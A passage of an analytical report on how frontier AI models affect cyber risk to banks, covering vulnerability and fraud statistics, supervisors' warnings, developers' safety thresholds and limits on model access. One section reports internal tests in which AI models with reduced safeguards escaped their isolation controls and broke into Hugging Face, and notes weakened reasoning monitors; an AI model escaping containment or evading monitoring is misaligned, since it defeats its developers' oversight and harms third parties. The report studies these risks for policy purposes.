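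Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears of the flaw. Of the 6,009 findings that outside security firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without that independent check. The quality of reports varied between projects. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains the analysis tool radare2 as a hobby, describes receiving 372 reports at once and spotting no false positives. One person cannot fix that many vulnerabilities within the 24 hours set by the project's policy.

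Severity ratings also need careful interpretation. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings.

Banks can fix their own code, but they also run open-source software that others, including volunteers, maintain. Even when a fix exists, firms often install it late. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that firms took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using.

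### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google's figure for the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The time is negative when attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is available, so a few very early attacks can make the average negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth 60 days before it, the mean is minus eight days but the median is plus five.

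Nearly all of this decline came before the models of 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, also says that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Figures for 2026 are mixed. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 per cent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, a number similar to earlier periods. The median can fall even if attackers work no faster, because a surge in new flaws lowers the average age of those available to attack.

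The security firm Rapid7 reports a much shorter average of three days for the exploitation of high-severity flaws in the third quarter, according to Townsend (2026) in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*. The firms start from different lists of flaws, so the three-day and 80-day figures do not show a trend.

Exploitation has so far grown more slowly than discovery. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, up from about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of them. The slower growth in exploitation is some comfort for defenders, but 37 per cent is still a substantial rise, and evidence of exploitation often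 appears months later.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. But people had reported these flaws so that others could fix them, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers use AI to find flaws themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is already measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, though the evidence is much stronger for discovery.

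### Break-ins at financial institutions

CrowdStrike's *2026 Financial Services Threat Landscape Report* (2026) recorded a 43 per cent rise over two years, or about 20 per cent a year, in hands-on intrusions at financial institutions, in which a person works inside the victim's systems. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions and does not say in its announcement whether it adjusted for growth in its own business. The figure also does not show how many of the intruders used AI.

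Another figure attributed to CrowdStrike, an 89 per cent rise in activity by "AI-enabled adversaries", does not appear in that announcement. It would be hard to interpret anyway, because such a figure could rise without any increase in attacks. If a gang that attacks 100 firms a year starts using a chatbot to polish its emails, all 100 attacks may count as AI-enabled.

Attackers can also become much faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Kutscher reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell mainly because the first group increasingly installed the second group's tools during the initial break-in.

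Townsend reports that AI appeared in 8 per cent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and Rapid7 itself says that attackers have been slow to adopt agents. The true share is probably higher, because break-ins seldom leave clear traces of AI use.

### Stolen money and reported fraud

Losses were already large before the 2026 models. CrowdStrike reports that North Korean groups stole 2.02 billion dollars in digital assets in 2025, 51 per cent more than the year before. A single theft, which used tampered software delivered through a supplier, accounted for 1.46 billion of it. Without that theft, the 2025 total would have been less than half of the roughly 1.34 billion implied for 2024. A yearly total that depends so heavily on one event is a poor measure of AI's effect. The groups did use AI to create false identities and fake recruiters, but CrowdStrike does not estimate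 how much of the stolen money depended on it.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has the most useful official figures on fraud, because its report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the totals.

| FBI figures for 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
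| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud losses | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

Total losses rose 26 per cent, or about 4.3 billion dollars. AI-related losses would account for only about a fifth of that rise, even if none of them would have happened without AI.

However, the label depends on what victims noticed. The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Someone who loses money to a scammer with an AI-written script has little reason to mention AI. Victims can also suspect AI when none was used, like the listeners who took most human voices for synthetic ones. IC3 reports that business email compromise was the second-largest category of loss, at 3 billion dollars. In this fraud, criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier by email, and victims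 are especially unlikely to know who or what wrote the message.

Loss figures also exclude the fraud that AI prevents. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. If AI increases both fraud attempts and the number that banks block, losses could stay level while the threat grows.

### What would count as a convincing test

AI could give attackers a significant uplift without a visible change in these totals. Suppose AI plays a part in 8 per cent of incidents and has doubled the output of the attackers who use it. Half of those incidents would not have happened without AI, so the overall count would be only about 4 per cent higher as a result. By comparison, reported fraud losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025 alone. The absence of a clear jump is therefore weak evidence against uplift while few attackers use AI.

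A good test would start with a baseline of several years, because comparing two months can be badly misleading. There were more critical flaws in March 2026 than in April. Epoch AI suggests this may be partly because people were using Mythos Preview to find bugs before it was announced. The announcement date therefore does not cleanly separate the periods before and after the model was in use.

An estimate of AI's effect on scam losses would also need a comparison group that AI affected less. Translation was one of the clearest benefits of AI for workers in scam compounds, so researchers could compare countries by language. For example, if losses to text-based scams rose 60 per cent in countries whose language few foreign scammers had spoken, and 25 per cent in English-speaking countries, the 35-point difference would be a rough estimate of what translation added. The estimate would be credible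 only if losses in the two groups had moved together in earlier years and neither group had changed its bank checks or reporting rules.

Finally, investigators would have to record AI use the same way everywhere. "No sign of AI" and "could not tell" should be separate answers, since most cases probably belong to the second. Examining every case thoroughly would cost too much, but police and banks could choose a few hundred at random and search the seized devices, servers and chat records for evidence of AI. That would give a better estimate of AI's share than a million complaints from people who never saw how the fraud was done.

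## How financial supervisors judge the risk

Most cyberattacks on banks have harmed one institution at a time, so loss statistics are little help in judging the risk of an attack that would stop many banks from operating at once. Central banks and other supervisors have therefore had to rely on expert opinion. They know from inspections how banks run their systems, but most of what they know about AI models' abilities has come from tests run by others.

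### From one break-in to a systemic crisis

Suppose thieves take 50 million euros from a bank with 5 billion euros of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The bank loses 1 per cent of its capital, but its customers can still pay their rent and other banks lose nothing. The attack would become systemic only if its effects spread far enough to disrupt the whole financial system, which would take several more steps.

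Supervisors usually start with something many banks share, such as a cloud provider, an operating system or a free software library. If 20 banks each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious outage in a given year, and the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is about one in 90 million. If all 20 instead depend on a single supplier with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, they all have an outage at once, on average once every 20 years. The expected number of outages is one a year in both cases. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF worry most about AI exposing flaws in shared software because those flaws could cause this kind of simultaneous failure.

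The banks then have to repair the flaw before attackers use it. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, warns that AI could cut the time available for repairs from weeks to hours. People who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they make it public, and attackers used to need more time after that to build a working exploit. With only hours, a bank would have to install a barely tested repair or stay exposed. A hasty update can itself cause an outage. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update cost the 500 largest American companies more than 5 billion dollars, according to estimates the ESRB cites.

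If enough banks go offline, or attackers disable a system that banks use to pay one another, payments stop arriving. A bank that expected 2 billion euros by noon may have planned to pay most of it out by three o'clock, so its own creditors go unpaid even though nobody attacked it. Banks cannot easily switch to another payment or settlement system. Adrian and colleagues cite disruptions at the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025 as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Neither disruption led to a financial crisis, so the system can survive some interruptions.

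In the last step, customers lose confidence. Those who could not reach their money, or who heard that others couldn't, may withdraw it as soon as they can. Banks lend out much of what customers deposit, so even a financially sound bank can run short of cash if too many people withdraw at once. AI-generated rumours could add to the alarm. Deposits at South Korea's largest banks fell after the autumn breaches, though nobody has shown that the breaches caused the fall.

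None of these steps is certain. Banks may use different software, restore their systems from backups within hours, or borrow from the central bank until customers calm down. The ESRB therefore distinguishes "systematic" risk, in which attackers hit many institutions independently, from systemic risk, in which the combined damage impairs the financial system. The Korean attacks hit several banks but interrupted no payments, so they were closer to systematic risk.

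### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB illustrates the difference with three invented scenarios, to which it attaches no probabilities.

| Scenario | Who suffers first | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Crime against weaker firms | Small banks, crypto firms and other financial companies | Authorities step in at one failing bank, some crypto firms go bankrupt, and customers move money to larger banks |
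| Long-term espionage | Large banks and financial authorities | Services keep running, but European institutions lose secrets, trust and market share |
| Coordinated disruption | Payment and settlement systems, and the most important banks | Key services fail across the EU, with severe short-term and long-term damage |

Only the third scenario disrupts the whole system. In it, a hostile state attacks several core systems at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and then leaks its AI model so that criminals join in. The crisis also depends on the ESRB's assumption that the payment systems' backup arrangements cannot absorb the attack. The scenario shows how a crisis could unfold if the backups failed, but it provides no evidence on whether they would, which a supervisor would need to find out.

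The scenarios also suggest that different kinds of uplift matter for different harms. More capable novices would mean more thefts and more trouble for small firms. A systemic crisis more plausibly requires a patient attacker who has several footholds at once and wants to cause disruption. A state service fits that description better than a beginner with an AI agent.

### How the main judgements differ

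Adrian and colleagues see the danger in scale more than in new kinds of attack. Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), takes the same view. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to bank chief executives, Buch (2026) wrote that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly amplify the speed and scale of existing ones. If so, banks already know most of the right defences but may not be able to apply them fast enough.

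Institutions disagree more about whether attackers or defenders benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) say only that costs "may favour attackers", and that the medium-term outcome depends on access to the best models, computing power and incentives. The ESRB, using much of the same evidence, describes a "decisive" advantage for attackers in the short to medium term. It bases this on constraints on banks, including old systems, slow suppliers and rules that require them to test changes. These constraints are real, but the ESRB has not measured how much they help attackers. Its reference to "hours" also describes what models can reportedly do, whereas the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was still 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's data.

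The strongest wording came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis. Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers in late August 2026. He considered AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system, according to reports by Seers for Reuters and by Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

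The FSB (2026) press release calls cyber risk the "most immediate concern". The phrase follows a sentence about what frontier AI models have added to the risks, so it probably means that cyber risk is the most pressing problem frontier AI creates, not that it outranks every other threat to finance. The release also warns about borrowing and high valuations in share markets, and *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warns of fragile government debt markets and weaknesses in private credit. Bailey was also more cautious about AI than the headlines were, saying that it "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. Still, the attention to AI was new. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his previous two letters had concentrated on other subjects, including the conflict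 in the Middle East and private credit.

All these institutions give reasons for doubt. The ESRB concedes that it has little data on how the models perform in real attacks, and expects defence to benefit more than attack in the long run, as it says happened with earlier technologies. Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against software built for a single institution, and that banks can add other controls around a weak system. But they warn that banks in poorer countries often buy such software from small vendors, who are slower to repair it. Banks already use AI to detect intrusions and fraud, which offsets some of the danger.

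The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, gives the clearest caution against overstating what the models can do. According to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, the committee's report finds that tests do not yet show that frontier models can reliably compromise well-defended targets. The committee still wants banks to strengthen their basic defences, so it differs from other supervisors in emphasis.

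None of these institutions calls the concern exaggerated, and Aldasoro and colleagues report that senior bankers have described the models as a serious threat. The lack of open dissent is weak evidence that everyone privately agrees, because officials have more to lose from missing a crisis than from warning of one that never happens, and bankers have little to gain by publicly telling their supervisor not to worry.

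### Several assessments, few sources

The agreement would be more persuasive if each institution had examined the models for itself. Most of them cite the same tests.

| Assessment | Evidence about AI models | Evidence about finance |
|---|---|---|
| IMF staff note | AISI tests, Anthropic's documents, security firms' figures | Past outages, shared suppliers |
| BIS bulletin | AISI tests, Anthropic's technical post, token prices | Flaw and breach counts, share prices |
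| ESRB report | AISI tests, developers' announcements | Shared suppliers, invented scenarios |
| Financial Policy Committee report | AISI tests, counts of flaws from Anthropic and the security firm Palo Alto Networks | Invented scenarios |
| ECB letter | The ESRB's warning and guidance from security agencies | Inspections and a 2024 test of banks' cyber resilience |

If five assessments each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about what the models can do, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong roughly one time in 3,000. If all five instead repeat the result of one test that has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading, they will all be wrong one time in five. The actual assessments fall between these two cases, because the institutions interpret the tests themselves and some add other data.

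On 7 July the ESRB published a formal warning and the ECB sent its letter. Buch cited the warning as grounds for immediate action, and the ESRB welcomed the letter, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

Caveats sometimes disappeared when one document repeated another's results. The ESRB writes that the latest models can complete every step of AISI's simulated company network, but not that they did so in only some attempts. In a box on Mythos Preview, Adrian and colleagues give its score of 84 per cent on the Firefox test but do not mention the missing browser defences. They also repeat CrowdStrike's ambiguous figure for the growth of "AI-enabled" attackers and its finding that the average time intruders need to move from the first computer to others fell by 65 per cent, to 29 minutes.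 The 29-minute average comes from real break-ins, but it does not show how many of the intruders used AI.

Share prices aren't an independent source either. Aldasoro and colleagues compared the shares of cybersecurity companies with the wider technology market and found that they fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but investors were reacting to the developer's own statement. It is also unclear what investors concluded, because a more dangerous world should increase demand for security products. They may have expected AI to make those products obsolete, or to help banks defend themselves without them.

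Supervisors have much better independent evidence about banks' weaknesses than about how much AI has strengthened attackers. The ECB examines every large euro-area bank each year, and *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the latest review found cybersecurity or information technology deficiencies at 92 per cent of them. Nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These findings do not depend on AISI or Anthropic, and they support the claim that many banks are exposed.

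### What supervisors asked banks to do

The ECB made the most specific demand. In July it wrote to the banks it supervises directly, giving them until 31 October to submit action plans with resources, responsibilities and dates. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) gives the number of banks as 110. Every bank had to explain how it would deal with a set of common problems, but Buch asked them only to consider the detailed measures, not to adopt every one. EU law on digital resilience already required much of this work.

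In the short term, Buch wanted banks to

- list their software, including parts from suppliers and open-source projects, and protect whatever is reachable from the internet first;
- repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, with enough staff to do it;
- improve their monitoring, if necessary with AI tools under human oversight;
- check whether suppliers can keep up, since a bank remains fully accountable for services it outsources.

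In the longer term, banks should replace outdated systems and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Buch advised them to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences. Banks should therefore rehearse recovery from more severe events, such as a fast attack through an unknown flaw, destructive malware or the loss of a cloud service.

The demands for speed and stability conflict because any patch can cause an outage. If one patch in 200 does so, a bank that installs 100 a month has a 39 per cent chance of at least one outage that month. At 300 patches, the chance is 78 per cent. Faster patching therefore makes sense only if the bank can quickly reverse a bad patch, and recovery tests are valuable even if the feared AI attacks never happen. The ECB also tried to free some staff time by postponing its yearly questionnaire on technology risk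 from September to February 2027.

Aldasoro and colleagues explain why supervisors cannot leave the search for software flaws to the banks. If a search costs a bank 1 million euros and saves it only 600,000, it has no financial reason to pay for it. But if 50 other banks use the same software, the search might save each of them 600,000 as well. Authorities can correct this by coordinating searches and requiring banks to share what they find. Martin reports that Bailey addressed the same shared exposure in August, urging firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many companies at once.

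Authorities elsewhere mostly issued guidance. Buch's letter lists a joint statement from May by the Bank of England, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury, and an advisory from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Aldasoro and colleagues also cite a June statement in which the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged leaders to patch faster and expose fewer systems. According to Adrian and colleagues, the United States relies on existing banking rules and guidance for the sector in its approach to banks. Germany's regulator BaFin assigned extra staff and money to supervising cyber risk, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. The South Korean and Indian authorities, by contrast, warned customers and alerted firms in response to attacks that had already happened.

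The FSB followed in October with 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. The practices concern banks' own use of AI more than attacks by outsiders.

### After the October deadline

Nine days after the deadline, the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) told euro-area finance ministers that supervisors were assessing the plans and would give the industry feedback on good practices. On 7 December Buch said the assessment was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The plans record what banks intend to do, so repair times and recovery test results would be better evidence that banks have become safer.

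The ECB's incident records could also help to test the idea that shared suppliers are the main danger. EconoTimes reports that outside providers were involved in about 20 per cent of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks. That percentage gives equal weight to a fault at one bank and a failure that stops ten, so supervisors would also need to know how many banks each incident affected and for how long.

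Some banks are already postponing other work to focus on security. In early December, HSBC paused non-mandatory system changes, a decision EconoTimes linked to warnings about AI and future threats to encryption.

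## Limits on access to the most capable models

AI developers can limit who may use a new model, which can give banks that postpone other work to repair their systems more time. A developer can keep the model in-house, give chosen partners access, or sell it to everyone and use filters to block certain requests. Anthropic and OpenAI each did all three at some point in 2026.

### From test results to thresholds

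The large developers publish safety frameworks saying what they will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

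Neither threshold requires a trial with human participants. OpenAI uses automated tests and expert examination to judge what the model can do, then infers what an attacker could do with it. It tracks a type of risk only if people could not already cause the same harm with older tools, such as those available in 2021. This fixed baseline makes uplift look larger than a comparison with last year's free model would, but it also keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed over several releases.

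The framework is meant to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about 21 billion dollars, roughly a tenth of the minimum under that definition. A model could therefore help with many bank thefts without causing the kind of harm the thresholds are meant to prevent.

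The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold vague and pointed out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated anything. OpenAI has since described the level more broadly in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which comes closer to describing uplift for a human attacker.

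Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which refers to uplift directly, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* effective from 8 July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their users, and automated research, but none for cyber misuse.

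| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must be able to do | Automate attacks (High), or exploit well-protected systems unaided (Critical) | Add severe expected harm by helping with high-impact attacks | No threshold for cyber misuse |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal review councils | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
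| What follows | High: safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A reviewed safety case before general release, and stronger security | For cyber misuse, whatever the company judges necessary |

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, the best-known limit on access so far, was not based on a published threshold. Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, but no new threshold for cyberattacks. Without one, outsiders cannot tell which test results would lead Anthropic to restrict another model.

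All three companies decide for themselves whether their models are too dangerous to sell, and competition can influence those decisions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it announces the change, finds that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that rests largely on what competitors are doing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development.

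### What OpenAI did at its highest threshold

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the threshold. The 2025 framework did not specify adequate safeguards for such a model, and OpenAI was supposed to halt development until it had specified them. The company paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls.

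OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the effects of these controls: a two-week pause in one kind of training, a larger training run that remained on hold, and monitoring that added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

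In practice, a Critical rating delayed the model's release and led to added safeguards, but did not prevent the release. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. One relies on automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and InfoQ notes that the system card reports such monitoring has become substantially less effective.

Restricting which customers can use a model also does not prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which other OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework after that break-in and the Astra findings.

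### From Project Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group under Project Glasswing. About 40 companies had access at first, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Anthropic expected developers less committed to safety to have similar capabilities before long, and wanted the makers of widely used software to find and fix its flaws first.

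| Date in 2026 | Change | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Selected companies |
| 2 June | Anthropic widens the programme | 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable) and selected partners (Mythos) |
| 12 June | The US government bars all foreign nationals from both models | Nobody outside Anthropic |
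| 26 June | Anthropic begins to restore Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
| 30 June | The US Commerce Department lifts the restriction | The public and partners again, from 1 July |
| 1 September and 9 November | Anthropic releases versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both | The public (Fable) and selected partners (Mythos) |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus answers it instead. Honest engineers whose requests are flagged by mistake still get some help, but attackers may too, subject to Opus's own safeguards. The CyberCartel gang used Opus and other models against banks.

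Even accurate filters of this kind block many legitimate users, because hostile requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests are hostile, and a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. It would block about 2,100 requests, more than 95 per cent of them from people doing legitimate work.

The June restriction was much cruder. The government cited national security and excluded people by nationality, wherever they were, so the restriction covered a French engineer defending a bank in New York as well as a foreign spy. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's citizenship. American defenders lost access too, while criminals could keep using open-weight models. The episode does show that a government can cut off access to a model within days if one company hosts it, which is impossible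 once the developer has published the parameters.

Anthropic may also hold back its next model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay in January. CyberScoop's summary describes a postponed release, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic is postponing the training itself by at least six weeks. The difference matters because, while training is postponed, there is no model that could leak or escape during tests.

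### Vetted access for defenders

OpenAI, by contrast, began by selling its general models to everyone and reserving a less restricted version for defenders. In February 2026 it announced a trusted-access pilot for security work, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. In April, about a week after the Mythos announcement, it gave vetted security firms, organisations and researchers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra cyber skills and fewer restrictions. Since June the two companies' access systems have looked much alike, with a filtered model for the public and looser safeguards for trusted customers.

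Anthropic had planned something similar since October 2024, mainly with biological and other weapons in mind, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). To make up for loosening the filters, the company would assess each partner's general trustworthiness and how beneficial its purpose was. It would also screen requests and answers in real time, examine conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly when someone bypassed the protections.

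Checking who the customer is helps because filters cannot tell a bank's engineer from a thief when both send identical requests. It works less well if someone steals the customer's credentials, as happened in several of the misuse cases Anthropic published in September. Monitoring can catch some of this misuse, but banks often insist that suppliers keep none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. How well it detects an intruder who spreads the work over many sessions would depend on what information the monitor can retain between sessions.

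### How much time the limits bought

OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Limits on access can lengthen this period and keep the strongest models away from most criminals while it lasts. But defenders benefit only if they finish fixing their systems before it ends.

The Mythos head start was short by that standard. Even if every fix had been ready on 7 April, at the median pace of 87 days half would still not have been in place on 3 July. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. Before the end of July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that could sometimes complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. The fixes were not ready in April, and in November Anthropic still knew of repairs for only 12 per cent of the open-source flaws it had reported.

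Kimi K3 remained far behind the best American models at writing difficult exploits, however, so restrictions may delay attacks on well-protected software for longer than they delay attacks on neglected networks. No developer can extend that delay by restricting its own model once others have published similar ones.

The head start also went to only a few organisations. Large American banks were testing Mythos Preview in April, while European bankers and regulators told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that they had not been able to try it. Smaller banks and those in poorer countries still benefited, because Glasswing's partners make software that almost everyone uses, and a fix by Microsoft protects small banks as well as JPMorgan. They gained nothing for software written only for them or bought from a small local vendor outside the programme. Widening access would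 help them, but each additional customer is another organisation whose passwords could be stolen. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, when only a few dozen organisations were supposed to have it.

### Would tighter limits have stopped the bank attacks?

The attackers in the autumn bank cases do not seem to have needed a restricted model.

| Case | Models known or reported | Likely effect of restricting only the strongest models |
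|---|---|---|
| South Korea | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, reportedly Claude | Little or none |
| CyberCartel | Claude Sonnet and Opus, Grok, Kimi | Little or none, unless the Fable model in the gang's settings was in use |
| India | Not named; publicly available tools | Unknown, probably little |

Stricter controls on ordinary commercial models might have done more. Anthropic blocked CyberCartel's access to Claude, but only after the gang had produced hundreds of reports on its targets. The Korean attacker would have been harder to stop, because DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the parameters of many of their models, which anyone can then run without an account.

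The limits on Mythos may have prevented more serious attacks, though prevented attacks leave no record. The Korean attacker got into badly maintained side systems. With Mythos and no safeguards, the same person might have reached the core systems of a well-defended bank. The cases do show, however, that weaker models are capable enough to help attackers rob institutions that have neglected basic security. Limits on the strongest models are better suited to preventing the rarer attacks on well-defended targets that worry financial supervisors most.

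### What the law covers

California's SB 53, the first American state law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

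- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers a model's help to a human with weapons of mass destruction, but not with hacking. The North Korean theft of 1.46 billion dollars in 2025 was large enough to qualify, and would have done so if an agent had committed it without meaningful supervision, but not if a model had merely advised the thieves. The Korean bank breaches of 2026 meet neither condition, because a person directed them and nobody has reported losses anywhere near a billion dollars.

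New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definition, after amendments that brought the two laws into line.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models, not specifically trouble in the financial system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI (2026)), closely follows the code's wording on cyber offence. The cyber risk they both describe is that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to start carrying them out. The model does not have to act alone; helping a human is enough. But a fraudster who uses a chatbot to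 rob one bank would probably not count, and the Korean attacks might not either, since they were broad but hardly sophisticated.

OpenAI's document turns this into three tiers. The middle tier covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", a description that would fit a criminal gang. The top tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. They mostly require companies to assess the risks, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents. Developers therefore still decide who gets access, unless a government intervenes by other means, as the United States did in June.

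## The debate: is capability uplift a first-order governance concern?

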